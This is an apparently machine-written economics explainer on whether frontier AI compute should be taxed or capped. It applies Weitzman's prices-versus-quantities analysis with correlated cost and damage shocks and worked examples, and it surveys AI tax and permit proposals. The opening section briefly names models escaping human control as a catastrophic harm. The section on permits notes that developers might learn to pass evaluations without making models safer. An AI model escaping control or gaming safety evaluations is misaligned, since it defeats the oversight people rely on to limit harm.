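# Taxes or caps for frontier AI when cost and damage uncertainty are correlated

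## How taxes and caps on AI differ under uncertainty

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of the day. Training them takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, and the models may do serious harm to people who had no say in building them. A government that wants to reduce that harm has two standard economic instruments: a tax on each unit of compute developers use, or a cap on total compute, with developers trading the right to use it. Economists have compared taxes and caps for half a century, often for pollution. In the basic theory, the choice matters only because governments must act before they know how valuable the activity is and how much damage it does. The usual analysis assumes these two unknowns are unrelated. If they are correlated, the ranking of tax and cap can change.

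### External harm and the two instruments

The case for either a tax or a cap begins with external harm, which is harm to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A developer deciding how much compute to put into its next model weighs the cost of chips and electricity against the revenue it expects. If the model later helps someone build a biological weapon, or escapes human control, nearly all of the loss falls on others. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list such catastrophic risk among the external harms of AI, because firms collect the gains from frontier development but do not factor the possible damage into their decisions about scaling and release. They also concede that the probability and size of this damage are speculative, which makes it hard to set a tax rate.

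Let activity, E, be the amount of compute that developers use in a year to train frontier models. Marginal abatement cost, a term from pollution control, is what society gives up when activity falls by one more unit. For AI, this is the unit's net private value, which is what the compute would have been worth to developers and their customers minus the cost of the chips and power. Marginal abatement cost falls as activity grows because developers put compute to its most valuable uses first, and f is how steeply it falls.

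Marginal damage is the expected harm to others from one more unit of activity. It may rise as activity grows, and b measures how steeply it rises.

A tax here means a fixed charge per unit of activity. Developers pay it and decide how much compute to use. A cap is a fixed limit on total activity. The government issues permits up to the limit, and developers trade them, which sets the permit price.

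Suppose first that everyone knows both curves. Marginal abatement cost is 100 − 2E and marginal damage is 25 + 0.5E, in money per unit, where E is the number of units of compute used. The curves cross at 30 units, where both equal 40. Another unit of compute is worth more than the harm it does until use reaches 30, and less after that. A tax of 40 leads developers to use 30 units, because they stop where the next unit would be worth less to them than the tax. A cap of 30 gives the same quantity, and developers bid the permit price up to 40. Compute is also divided among firms in the same way under both policies, because each firm uses it until its last unit is worth 40 to it. If the government auctions the permits, both policies raise 1,200.

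Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities*, which founded this literature, starts from the equivalence of taxes and caps. Regulators need exactly the same information to set the right price as to set the right quantity, and Weitzman was impatient with the view, then common among economists, that a tax requires less of them. He argued that any advantage one instrument has in principle must come from what the regulator does not know.

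### The regulator moves first

In Weitzman's model, the regulator first announces a tax rate or a cap. It knows the slopes and average heights of both curves, but not the cost shock, θ, which shifts the whole marginal abatement cost curve up or down. Firms then learn θ by seeing their own costs and opportunities, and they respond. The regulator cannot revise the rate or cap until the regulatory period ends.

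Weitzman interpreted θ mainly as information the regulator lacks, and only secondarily as true randomness. This fits AI fairly well, because a laboratory that finds a better way to train models knows before the regulator does that another unit of compute has become more valuable.

An ideal instrument would be a schedule with a different tax or cap for every possible surprise. Weitzman set this aside as impractical because such a schedule is expensive to draw up and hard to understand, and often only the producer knows the true θ. The choice between a tax and a cap would hardly matter if the regulator could revise either one continuously and firms adjusted at once. Weitzman instead asked whether a regulator who must set one number and keep it for a while should set a price or a quantity.

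Write marginal abatement cost as a + θ − fE and marginal damage as c + bE, and let E₀ be the activity at which the two cross when θ is zero. Once θ arrives, three levels of activity matter:

- the ideal level is E₀ + θ/(f + b);
- the level under the tax is E₀ + θ/f;
- the level under the cap is E₀.

Under a tax, firms adjust in the right direction but too far, because the charge per unit stays constant while the harm from each further unit rises. Under a cap, they do not adjust at all. The tax's error is b/f times as large as the cap's. This implies the slope rule that, when shocks are uncorrelated, a tax beats a cap if and only if b is smaller than f.

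The size of the advantage also has a simple form. If σ² is the variance of θ, the expected gain from choosing the tax over the cap is

Δ = σ²(f − b) / (2f²).

Weitzman wrote the formula for a desirable good, such as clean air, so his marginal benefit curve takes the place of marginal damage. With no cost uncertainty, the formula gives zero, meaning taxes and caps perform equally well, as they do under full knowledge. More cost uncertainty increases the loss from choosing the wrong instrument but never changes which one is better.

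### A worked example

Adding a cost shock θ to the earlier curves makes marginal abatement cost 100 + θ − 2E, where θ is +10 or −10 with equal chance. Marginal damage is still 25 + 0.5E. The regulator does not know θ in advance, so it plans for the average and chooses between a tax of 40 and a cap of 30.

| Cost shock | Ideal activity | Activity under the tax | Loss under the tax | Activity under the cap | Loss under the cap |
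|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 34 | 35 | 1.25 | 30 | 20 |
| −10 | 26 | 25 | 1.25 | 30 | 20 |

Each loss is the area of a triangle, which is half the gap between marginal value and marginal damage times the number of units by which activity misses the ideal. In the top row, compute is more valuable than expected. The cap holds activity at 30 units, four below the ideal, where the permit price is 50 and marginal damage is 40, so the loss is ½ × 10 × 4 = 20. The tax lets activity reach 35 units, one above the ideal, where marginal damage is 42.5 and marginal value is 40, so the loss is ½ × 2.5 × 1 = 1.25. The bottom row mirrors the top, so the expected losses are also 20 under the cap and 1.25 under the tax. The expected loss is therefore 18.75 lower under the tax, which matches the formula's result of 100 × (2 − 0.5) / 8.

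If marginal damage rises by 4 per unit instead of 0.5 and still equals 40 at 30 units, the tax, the cap and the firms' behavior stay the same. The ideal levels move closer to 30, to about 31.7 and 28.3, because a steeper damage curve makes any departure from 30 more costly. Expected losses are about 33.3 under the tax and 8.3 under the cap, a difference of 25 in the cap's favor.

Weitzman examined extreme cases that are relevant to AI. When marginal damage is nearly flat, the regulator knows how much damage each unit does and can set the tax at that amount. When the marginal abatement cost curve is nearly flat, a small error in the tax produces an enormous error in activity. When that curve is very steep, a tax and a cap give almost the same result, and other considerations should decide. The case for a cap is strongest where damage changes abruptly around some critical level, such as the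 pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming or the level of offense that just overcomes a given defense, to use two of Weitzman's examples. A similar case for a cap applies if a regulator believes that developers lose control of their models past some level of training compute, whereas a regulator who thinks each extra unit adds about the same small risk should lean toward a tax.

He also noticed that, in the formula, the loss from wrongly choosing a tax grows without limit as the damage curve becomes very steep or the abatement cost curve very flat. Wrongly choosing a cap causes very large losses only under much narrower conditions. He thought this would lead many planners who were unsure of the slopes to prefer caps.

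Weitzman's quantity instrument was an order to each producer, whereas modern permits can be traded. He found that the advantage of taxes over such orders increases with the number of independent producers, because a common price shifts production toward those who can do it most cheaply. Tradable permits have the same effect among developers. A tax and a tradable cap therefore differ only in the total amount of compute they lead to, and the slope rule applies to that total.

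### Why damage uncertainty drops out

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator knows the damage curve, which is unrealistic for AI. But in Weitzman's model, even deep uncertainty about catastrophe does not settle the choice in favor of a cap.

A damage shock, η, shifts the marginal damage curve up or down at every level of activity. Firms do not pay for the damage, so they do not respond to η under either instrument. Activity is always 30 under the cap, while under the tax it is 35 or 25, depending only on θ. If η is independent of θ, high damage is as likely to coincide with 35 units as with 25, so on average the swings in activity do not raise or lower the unexpected harm.

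Let η be +10 or −10 with equal chance, independently of θ. There are now four equally likely cases, with ideal activity of 30, 38, 22 and 30. This uncertainty about damage adds 20 to the expected loss under either instrument, raising it from 1.25 to 21.25 under the tax and from 20 to 40 under the cap. The tax's expected loss is still 18.75 lower.

These results assume that uncertainty about costs is independent of uncertainty about damages. Weitzman defended the assumption by arguing that the unknowns on the two sides are likely to be quite different. For air pollution, they are abatement technology on the cost side and the weather on the damage side. That argument is harder to make for AI, where one advance in capability could plausibly shift both the cost and damage curves. Correlation changes the ranking of taxes and caps, as Weitzman acknowledged in a footnote.

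### Taxes that people have proposed for AI

The slope rule assumes that a tax or cap is meant to limit a harmful activity. Most of the AI taxes now under discussion have a different purpose. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, start from the fact that about three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labor, a tax base that will shrink if AI displaces workers. They accept a tax on tokens, the small units of data that models read and produce, if it falls on final consumers and exempts businesses. They reject a tax on compute for now because it would discourage building data centers, and they compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

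Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* makes a similar complaint, that such a tax could slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness. This is a sound objection to a tax meant only to raise revenue. But if compute does cause external harm, the tax is meant to discourage some of its use, and the innovation lost is the marginal abatement cost. A regulator has to weigh that loss against the damage avoided, so the loss alone does not refute the case for the tax.

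Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, work out the token tax in more detail. Providers would pay a percentage of the sale price of inference, the running of a finished model, at the point of sale. The tax is meant to address fiscal crisis, falling living standards, global inequality and citizens' gradual loss of influence over their governments. The paper also considers taxing floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps used to measure compute, but mostly prefers taxing tokens, because a developer who learned to produce the same tokens with half the computation would pay half the FLOP tax while displacing just as much human work.

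That is a good reason if the harm is displaced work. If the harm comes from what a very large training run may create, a surcharge on consumer tokens reduces it only indirectly, by lowering the sales a developer can expect. The surcharge could even backfire. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written in the days of GPT-4, the commentator Zvi argued that a proposed tax on each call to a language model would burden everyday use, where the danger per call is low, and favor the most powerful models, whose answers are valuable enough to cover the charge. Citing existential danger, Zvi wanted a tax on training runs instead, rising more than in proportion to their size. Faivre and Cen also lean toward taxing close to the upstream activity, as a general principle, where harm arises in production and is hard to reverse.

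In the US Congress, the main concern is jobs. Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) in the House in the summer of 2026. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, major AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever raises more, and the rates would increase as unemployment rose above 5 percent. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* also discusses a broader bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June. It would impose a one-time 50 percent levy on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public a stake in them.

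Neither bill proposes a tax in Weitzman's sense. One charges a percentage of the token price, so the charge per token falls whenever tokens get cheaper. The other imposes a one-time levy, which does not depend on how much compute a company uses next year. Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The wider field looks much the same. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), an October survey for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, covers token taxes, chip tariffs, levies on data centers' electricity and much else. The aims in its summary are public revenue, fairness to the communities around data centers, fewer layoffs, less speculative investment and a check on concentrated power. They do not include preventing catastrophic harm. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complained in August that the debate had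 moved on to "which tax?" before lawmakers had settled more basic questions, starting with what they were trying to do. Virginia's tax on data centers' electricity use may be one of the closest measures to a charge on compute that legislatures have approved. It is apparently the first of its kind in the country, by Faivre and Cen's account.

### Permits that people have proposed for AI

There are fewer proposals for caps, and the main ones are essays, papers and scenarios rather than bills, but they address catastrophic harm more directly. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph's article for the World Economic Forum, proposes that a regulator identify high-stakes training runs by their compute and signs of capability, then limit the total compute available for them in a given period. Developers would trade permits, and independent evaluations would determine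 how many each developer needs per unit of compute, with fewer required for those with stronger safeguards. The scheme aims to promote safety and prevent misuse.

Christoph admits that "Compute is not harm", and the risk weights are an attempt to make the cap track harm more closely. Because the cap fixes risk-weighted compute, raw compute can grow as evaluation results improve. That is an advantage if the evaluators are good, but if developers learn to pass evaluations without making their models safer, the cap loosens without a decision to loosen it.

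In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a scheme meant to address energy use, emissions and the survival of smaller firms. It covers only inference, because they think capping training as well would damage research. Each company receives free allowances based on how much computing it already does, multiplied by a benchmark for energy per operation. Companies that compute more therefore receive more allowances, so the scheme puts more pressure on efficiency than on total energy use.

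One theorem shows that companies under the permit scheme use fewer FLOPs than they otherwise would, but its proof takes the permit price as given and includes no uncertainty. A firm facing a known permit price behaves just as it would under a tax at that rate, so the theorem cannot help anyone choose between a tax and a cap.

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends and calls Plan A, proposes the most ambitious cap. In it, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence until 2040. Participating countries limit the growth of their compute and robot production, auction tradable permits, and pay out the proceeds as a dividend. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely sympathetic review, quotes the limit as a fourfold increase per year and the price of a robot permit in 2032 as about $200,000. The reviewer expected a higher price.

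Under a cap, that disagreement does not harm the plan, because if the reviewer is right, permits cost more but the number of robots stays the same. If the government had instead set a robot tax of $200,000, there would be more robots than it planned for. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats the permit scheme as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. That is reasonable when considering who ends up with the money, but it holds for the amount of compute that companies build only if nobody is surprised by what compute is worth. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the people who wrote the plan put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

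## How correlation changes the choice between a tax and a cap

When compute is worth more than the regulator expected, developers use more of it under a tax but cannot under a cap. The slope rule assumes that such surprises are uncorrelated with surprises about danger. If compute tends to be unusually dangerous when it is unusually valuable, a tax lets developers use more of it when it is most dangerous, and the case for a cap is stronger than the slopes alone imply. If compute tends to be unusually safe when it is unusually valuable, the case for a tax is stronger.

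Activity is again the compute that developers use in a year to train frontier models. The correlation is between the cost shock, θ, and the damage shock, η. It is positive when compute that is worth more than expected also tends to do more harm than expected.

### Deriving the advantage of a tax

Marginal abatement cost is a + θ − fE, as before, and marginal damage is now c + η + bE. The shocks θ and η both average zero. The regulator sets the cap at E₀, where the two expected curves cross, and the tax at their shared value there. Correlation affects how well each policy performs but not where it should be set, because a tax that shifted average activity d units away from E₀ would cost society ((f + b)/2)d² on average, however the shocks are correlated. In the running example, the best tax is still 40 and the best cap is still 30.

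Let e be the number of units by which activity departs from E₀. At E₀ the expected curves cross, so the first extra unit brings a net gain of θ − η. Each further unit brings less, because its value falls by f and its damage rises by b. A move of e units therefore changes society's net benefit by

(θ − η)e − ((f + b)/2)e².

A cap keeps e at zero. Under a tax e is θ/f, whatever the damage shock. Writing E[ ] with square brackets for an average over all possible shocks, the expected gain from choosing the tax over the cap is

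Δ = E[θe] − ((f + b)/2)E[e²] − E[ηe].

The first term is the benefit of using more compute when it is valuable and less when it is not. With e = θ/f it equals σ²/f, where σ² is the variance of θ. The second term, (f + b)σ²/(2f²), reflects the falling value and rising damage of successive units. The third is the average product of the damage surprise and the swing in activity, and it equals cov(θ, η)/f. Together they give

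Δ = [(f − b)σ² − 2f cov(θ, η)] / (2f²).

When the shocks are independent, their covariance is zero and the formula reduces to the slope rule. Otherwise, the tax's advantage is what it would be with independent shocks minus cov(θ, η)/f, where f is the slope of marginal abatement cost. When f is close to zero, a small surprise in value causes a large change in activity under a tax, so even a modest positive covariance greatly reduces the tax's advantage.

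Weitzman gave this result in a footnote to the remark that uncertainty about benefits does not appear in his main formula. In his notation, apart from the symbol for the covariance, it reads

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + (σ² − 2cov)/(2C″).

C″ and B″ are the slopes of the marginal cost and marginal benefit of Weitzman's desirable good. For AI, that good is abatement, meaning compute that developers do not use. So C″ corresponds to f. B″ is negative because each further unit of abatement brings less benefit, so it corresponds to −b. These substitutions make the two formulas identical. The covariance also keeps its sign, because anything that raises the private value of compute raises the cost of abatement, and anything that raises the harm from compute raises the benefit of abatement.

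Weitzman explained that a producer facing a fixed price cuts back when costs are high. If the good is also unusually valuable at those times, "a cutback may not really be in order". Fixing the quantity instead prevents the cutback. If costs and benefits are negatively correlated, the producer cuts back when the good is least valuable, which is what society would want.

### The test in terms of φ

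The covariance is awkward to reason about because it depends on the units of both shocks. Dividing it by the variance of θ gives the damage response ratio, φ. If φ is 0.4, then compute that turns out to be worth 10 more per unit than expected does, on average, 4 more harm per unit than expected. Dividing the formula through by σ² and rearranging gives a simple test: the tax beats the cap if and only if

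b/f < 1 − 2φ.

When φ is zero, this is the slope rule. Because of the factor of two, raising φ by 0.1 weakens the case for a tax as much as raising the ratio of slopes by 0.2.

*Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* (Karp and Traeger, 2018) derives the same inequality geometrically. The paper is about climate policy and uses φ for shocks that outlast the regulatory period, but the one-period version of its argument is general. A shift in the damage curve changes the ideal level of activity but not what firms do under a tax or a cap. If damage rises along with value, the ideal level rises less than it otherwise would, so it is closer to the level under the cap and further from the level under the tax.

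In their diagram the two curves always shift in a fixed proportion, but the test does not require this. Any damage shock is the sum of a part, φθ, that follows the cost shock θ and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder adds the same expected loss under both instruments, for the same reason that independent damage uncertainty dropped out of the original analysis. Only the part that follows θ affects the ranking.

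φ is therefore different from the correlation coefficient, which measures how reliably two things move together but not how far. In fact φ equals the correlation coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of η and divided by the standard deviation of θ. A perfect correlation hardly matters if the regulator already knows the damage to within a narrow range, whereas a loose one can decide the choice if the damage is very uncertain.

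The shocks are also surprises, so expected changes contribute nothing to φ. If the regulator expects both the value and the danger of a unit of compute to double next year, it should allow for this when it sets next year's tax or cap, but the doubling is not a shock. Instead, φ depends on whether the regulator would have reason to raise its estimate of the danger if compute proved more valuable than it had forecast. Neither value nor danger has to cause the other, since a common cause could affect both.

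### The worked example with correlated shocks

In the running example, marginal abatement cost is 100 + θ − 2E, where θ is +10 or −10 with equal chance, so its variance is 100. Marginal damage is now 25 + η + 0.5E. If θ and η are independent, the tax is better than the cap by 18.75.

Suppose η is +8 whenever θ is +10, and −8 whenever θ is −10. When compute is unexpectedly valuable, the tax of 40 lets activity rise from 30 to 35 units, as before. But each unit is now more harmful too, so the ideal level is only 30.8. At 35 units, the last unit is worth 40 and does damage of 50.5, so the loss is ½ × 10.5 × 4.2 = 22.05. Under the cap, activity stays at 30, where another unit would be worth 50 and do damage of 48. That loss is ½ × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the tax is worse by 21.25.

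The table gives the results for several damage shocks. Activity is 35 under the tax and 30 under the cap in every row. When θ is −10, the activity levels are mirrored around 30 and the losses are the same.

| Damage shock when θ is +10 | φ | Ideal activity | Loss under the tax | Loss under the cap | Advantage of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −0.8 | 37.2 | 6.05 | 64.8 | 58.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 34 | 1.25 | 20 | 18.75 |
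| +3.75 | 0.375 | 32.5 | 7.81 | 7.81 | 0 |
| +8 | 0.8 | 30.8 | 22.05 | 0.8 | −21.25 |
| +12 | 1.2 | 29.2 | 42.05 | 0.8 | −41.25 |

The covariance term accounts for all the differences in the last column. With shocks of 8 in step, the covariance is 80 and the tax loses 80/2 = 40 of its advantage. The tax loses 60 with shocks of 12 in step and gains 40 with shocks of 8 in opposition.

The tax and the cap do equally well when the ideal level of activity is 32.5, halfway between 30 and 35. Overshooting the ideal causes the same loss as undershooting it by the same amount, so the better instrument is always the one that brings activity closer to the ideal.

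When the shocks move in opposite directions, the tax can make activity move too little. If compute is worth 10 more per unit and does 8 less harm, the ideal increase is 7.2 units, but developers paying the tax add only 5. Between this case and the case of no damage shock, the tax is exactly right when φ equals −b/f, which is −0.25 here. A cost shock of +10 then comes with a damage shock of −2.5, and the ideal activity is 35. Marginal damage at 35 units is 25 − 2.5 + 17.5 = 40, the same as the tax. The damage shock lowers marginal damage by 2.5 and the extra five units raise it by 2.5, so a constant tax remains correct.

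Real shocks would not be perfectly correlated. If η is again +8 or −8 but has the same sign as θ only three times in four, the correlation coefficient is 0.5 and φ is 0.4. The expected loss is then 18.05 under the tax and 16.8 under the cap, so the cap is better by only 1.25. If the damage shocks double to 16 and everything else stays the same, including the correlation coefficient, φ rises to 0.8 and the cap is better by 21.25, the same margin as when shocks of 8 were perfectly correlated.

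### Two thresholds for φ

If φ exceeds ½, then 1 − 2φ is negative. No ratio of slopes is that low, so the cap is better even if marginal damage is flat.

Weitzman's case for a tax was strongest when marginal damage was flat, but it relied on the regulator knowing how much harm each unit does. With a flat damage curve, every unit does the same harm, but the regulator may still misjudge how much. With positive correlation, it underestimates that harm when developers most want to expand.

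Suppose each unit of compute causes 40 of harm on average, however much developers use, and θ is still ±10. If the harm turns out to be 45 when compute is unexpectedly valuable and 35 when it is not, φ is ½. In the first case, the ideal is to add 2.5 units. Developers add 5 under a tax and none under a cap, so the two instruments tie. If the harm is instead 48 in the first case and 32 in the second, the ideal increase is one unit and the cap wins by 15. A regulator that thinks every unit adds about the same risk can therefore conclude that a tax is better only if it also believes that φ is below ½.

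The other threshold is φ = 1, where harm rises by as much as value. The ideal activity then stays at E₀ whatever the cost shock. If the two shocks also move in exact proportion, the cap is perfect. Karp and Traeger point out that this can happen even when the damage curve is almost flat.

Above 1, society would want activity to fall when compute becomes more valuable, because the harm rises by even more. In the last row of the table, compute is worth 10 more per unit than expected and does 12 more harm, so the ideal is to cut activity to 29.2 units. Under the tax, activity instead grows to 35. The cap is slightly too loose, even though the permit price rises from 40 to 50, which would ordinarily suggest that the cap is too tight.

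But the cap is not accurate at every φ above ½. As φ rises above 1, the ideal falls further below 30 and the loss under the cap grows. The tax always does worse, because it moves activity away from the ideal. A regulator that believes φ is well above 1 should prefer a cap to a tax, but should also want a way to tighten the cap quickly.

### What Stavins added

Few readers followed up on Weitzman's footnote. Bennear (2024), in *Robert N. Stavins (1948–)*, a chapter on the Harvard environmental economist's career, recalls that the usual lesson from Weitzman's paper was that uncertainty about benefits does not affect the choice of instrument. Two decades after that paper, Stavins (1996) challenged the lesson in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, arguing that, with plausible parameter values, correlation would favor a quantity limit over the conventional choice of a tax.

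One of his examples, which Karp and Traeger retell, concerns ground-level ozone. Sunlight helps produce this ozone, so keeping it down to a given level costs more on a sunny day. People also spend more time outdoors on sunny days and breathe more of it. The marginal cost of abatement and the marginal damage therefore rise together. Polluters paying a fixed tax would abate less on those days because abatement costs more, even though more people are exposed.

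Stavins's example poses a problem for Weitzman's defense of independence, which treated the weather as affecting only damages, because in the example the weather affects costs as well.

Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, mentions another common cause, a worldwide surge in demand. Firms then have to abate while producing more, which is costly, and abatement is worth more because other industries are polluting more too. Kang also gives a case of negative correlation. If inventors have limited time, progress on technology that makes abatement cheaper may slow progress on technology that captures pollution or reduces its effects. Cheap abatement would then tend to go with high damage from the remaining pollution.

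A common cause determines the sign of φ but not its size, which also depends on how uncertain damage is compared with cost. Kang quotes Stavins's judgment that benefits are usually much more uncertain than costs. According to Kang, this is because regulators can often learn about costs from abatement technologies and compliance spending, while benefits depend on health and ecological effects that are harder to measure.

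Even a weak correlation can reverse the choice when damages are much more uncertain than costs. Suppose the standard deviation of the damage shock is three times that of the cost shock. In the running example, where the damage curve is a quarter as steep as the abatement cost curve, the tax and the cap perform equally well at a correlation coefficient of 0.125. A coefficient above one sixth puts φ above ½, and the cap is then better whatever the slopes. Correlations that weak would be hard to detect in most data, so a regulator could easily treat the shocks as independent and choose the wrong instrument.

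Stavins thought the opposite reversal, from a cap to a tax, less likely. The two reversals have different thresholds, which depend on the slopes because the instruments tie when φ is (1 − b/f)/2. If the slopes favor a tax, b/f is between zero and one, so the threshold is never more than ½. If the slopes favor a cap, b/f can be any number above one, so the threshold can be arbitrarily negative. Large damage uncertainty alone would not make one reversal more likely than the other, because it magnifies negative and positive correlations equally.

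With the steeper damage curve from the earlier example, which rises by 4 per unit, the cap is better by 25 when shocks are independent. The tax is better if φ is below −½. For example, damage shocks of 8 in the opposite direction to θ would make the tax better by 15. But if the damage curve were ten times as steep as the abatement cost curve, φ would have to be below −4.5. When compute was worth 10 more per unit than expected, its harm per unit would have to be more than 45 lower than expected. Weitzman's argument for a cap was strongest in cases like this, where damage rises abruptly.

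According to Bennear's account of the paper, either reversal can occur under reasonable levels of correlation. That is fair when the slopes of the damage and abatement cost curves are close, since a small φ of either sign can then change which instrument is better. Stavins's caution matters more as the damage curve gets steeper relative to the abatement cost curve.

### Choosing when the sign of the correlation is unknown

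If a regulator has no idea whether φ is positive or negative, its choice should depend on whether it is willing to assign rough probabilities to the possibilities.

If the regulator is uncertain about φ, only the average of its beliefs about φ matters, because the advantage of the tax changes linearly with φ for a given amount of cost uncertainty. In the running example, suppose φ is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8. The tax is 21.25 worse than the cap in the first case and 58.75 better in the second. On average it is 18.75 better, the same as if the shocks were independent. The slope rule therefore still applies when the regulator's beliefs are evenly balanced between positive and negative values of φ.

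Kang studies a regulator that does not assign odds and instead chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. It knows the average marginal damage and the range of possible costs, but not how damage and costs are related. In the version closest to Weitzman's problem, marginal damage is flat. The regulator may charge firms according to any schedule, not just a single tax rate or limit. Kang proves that it should still choose a fixed quantity limit, set where expected marginal abatement cost equals average marginal damage.

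The running example shows why, if marginal damage is flat and averages 40. Under a tax, activity is 35 or 25 with equal chance. In the worst case for the tax, each unit of compute does harm of 80 when activity is 35 and none when it is 25. Expected damage is then 1,400 under the tax and 1,200 under a cap of 30. The cap's figure stays the same however the harm is split between the two cases, as long as it averages 40. The tax makes better use of compute, but this is worth 25 to developers and their customers, much less than the extra 200 in damage. A more elaborate schedule that let activity vary would carry the same risk, because harm per unit could be high when activity is high.

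If the regulator knows that the correlation is negative, this worst case is impossible. The worst remaining case is that value and danger are unrelated, and Kang finds that the regulator should then charge a uniform price equal to average marginal damage. In the example, this tax is at least 25 better than the cap. This part of the result depends on a flat damage curve. If the curve rose, the slope rule would apply again for a regulator choosing only between one tax rate and one cap, because the worst case would still be that the shocks are unrelated.

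Kang's result is a good reason not to adopt a tax merely in the hope that valuable compute will prove safe. It is a weaker general argument for caps, because it gives full weight to an extreme possibility that the regulator may think very unlikely. Kang accepts that a regulator with credible information about the distribution of harm would more naturally weigh outcomes by their probability, and stresses that policymakers should still pay for monitoring and data where these are worth the cost. Even a rough estimate of φ could be very useful, because the choice between a tax and a cap often flips at a value not far from zero.

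The same paper also considers correlation among users, where the regulator knows the average harm but not whether the people who want a good most do the most harm with it. Here too the safest policy is a quantity limit, but it applies to each user separately, like the laws Kang cites that restrict how many guns one person may buy in a month. The equivalent for AI would be a ceiling on each developer's compute. A tradable cap would not give the same protection, because if the developers who value compute most were also the most dangerous, trading would move permits toward them, much as a uniform tax would leave them with the largest share of compute.

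## Which way the correlation runs when AI capability gets cheaper

The cost in the formula is the cost of doing without AI, which usually rises when better chips and algorithms make AI cheaper to produce. These advances may also make AI more dangerous. If they do, cost and harm are positively correlated, which favors a cap. A negative correlation would favor a tax, but falling production costs don't create one when harm rises, because the formula doesn't use production costs.

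The sign of the correlation depends on whether the damage curve has shifted or people are just using more AI, and on whether the regulator limits compute or the capability it produces.

### What it costs to do without AI

Let activity again be the compute that developers use in a year to train frontier models. Suppose the gross value of another unit is 160 − 2E and chips and power cost 60 per unit. The net value is then 100 − 2E, which is the marginal abatement cost in the running example. If the cost of chips and power unexpectedly falls to 50, the net value becomes 110 − 2E. The fall of 10 in the cost of compute raises the marginal abatement cost by 10, so θ is +10.

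The fall in price raises the cost of obeying a cap. Without regulation, developers would stop where another unit had no net value, at 50 units before the fall and 55 after it. A cap of 30 therefore costs them and their customers 400 before the fall and 625 after it.

Karp and Traeger derive the same equivalence for pollution. They define abatement as the gap between unregulated and actual emissions, and its cost as the benefit firms lose by emitting less. The marginal cost of abating is then the same curve as the marginal benefit of emitting. Anything that makes the regulated activity more profitable raises this curve.

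The opposite intuition probably comes from clean technology. Many environmental economists have assumed that innovation lowers the marginal abatement cost curve everywhere. In *On the Impact of Innovation on the Marginal Abatement Cost Curve*, Amir, Germain and Van Steenberghe (2008) model a firm that produces with capital and polluting energy. They find that the assumption always holds only for end-of-pipe technology, such as scrubbers that remove sulfur dioxide from exhaust gases. Innovation that makes the whole production process more efficient raises the curve if capital and energy complement each other, which they consider the natural case. Belloc and Bimonte (2025) describe a continuing controversy between the two views. But most advances in AI, such as better chips, improve production itself, so they are closer to the second kind of innovation than to scrubbers.

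### More harm from more use

Cheaper chips lead developers to use more compute, which does more harm. Under the tax of 40, activity again rises from 30 to 35 units, marginal damage rises from 40 to 42.5, and total harm rises from 975 to about 1,181. But the marginal damage curve is still 25 + 0.5E, so the damage shock, η, is zero. Developers have moved along the curve, and its slope, b, already accounts for the extra harm.

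A regulator could easily mistake this for correlation. If it compared the value of compute with marginal damage over several years under the tax, it would see marginal damage rise by 2.5 whenever value rose by 10, and might conclude that φ was 0.25. In general, the false estimate equals b/f, because each unit increase in θ raises activity under a tax by 1/f, and each extra unit of activity adds b to marginal damage.

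This error counts the slope of the damage curve twice. A tax beats a cap if b/f < 1 − 2φ, but replacing φ with b/f changes the test to b/f < 1/3. The regulator would then reject the tax whenever b/f was between one third and one, even though the shocks were independent and the slope rule favored a tax.

To avoid the error, the regulator has to compare harm at the same level of activity. φ depends on whether the thirtieth unit of compute turned out more dangerous than expected, regardless of what happened to the units after it. This is easier to see under a cap, which holds activity fixed.

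### When the regulator limits capability

Whether an advance shifts the damage curve depends on what the regulator counts as activity. Let C be the compute that developers use and K the capability they get from it, measured by the compute it would have taken at the start of the regulatory period. Then

K = A × C,

where A is efficiency. It starts at 1 and rises to 2 if a new algorithm lets developers get the same capability from half the compute.

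Suppose the regulator taxes or caps capability, K. If compute costs 60 per unit, a unit of capability costs 60/A, so doubling A from 1 to 2 cuts that cost from 60 to 30. The net value of every unit of capability rises by 30, which is a large cost shock. Marginal damage depends on the amount of capability, so it stays the same at any given K. The covariance between the cost and damage shocks is therefore zero, and the slope rule applies.

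The damage curve would shift only if lower costs themselves made AI more dangerous. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The performance effect gives each developer more capability for the same money, while the access effect lets more people afford any given capability. They expect the largest investors to discover dangerous capabilities first and smaller investors to reach those capabilities later, as costs fall.

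The performance effect adds capability, so it is a movement along the damage curve, as is much of the access effect. Under a cap that fixes total capability, buyers pay the production cost plus the permit price, and this total must stay at the level where they demand exactly the permitted amount. If the production cost falls by 30, the permit price therefore rises by 30, and the same buyers end up with the same capability as before. Under a tax, more buyers gain access, but only because total capability grows.

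Wider access shifts the damage curve when the people gaining it are outside the scheme, such as users of small models, foreign developers or thieves. Once a frontier developer has shown that something is possible, more efficient training lets outsiders reproduce it sooner. Each unit of frontier capability then leads to more harm, even though the regulated total has not changed.

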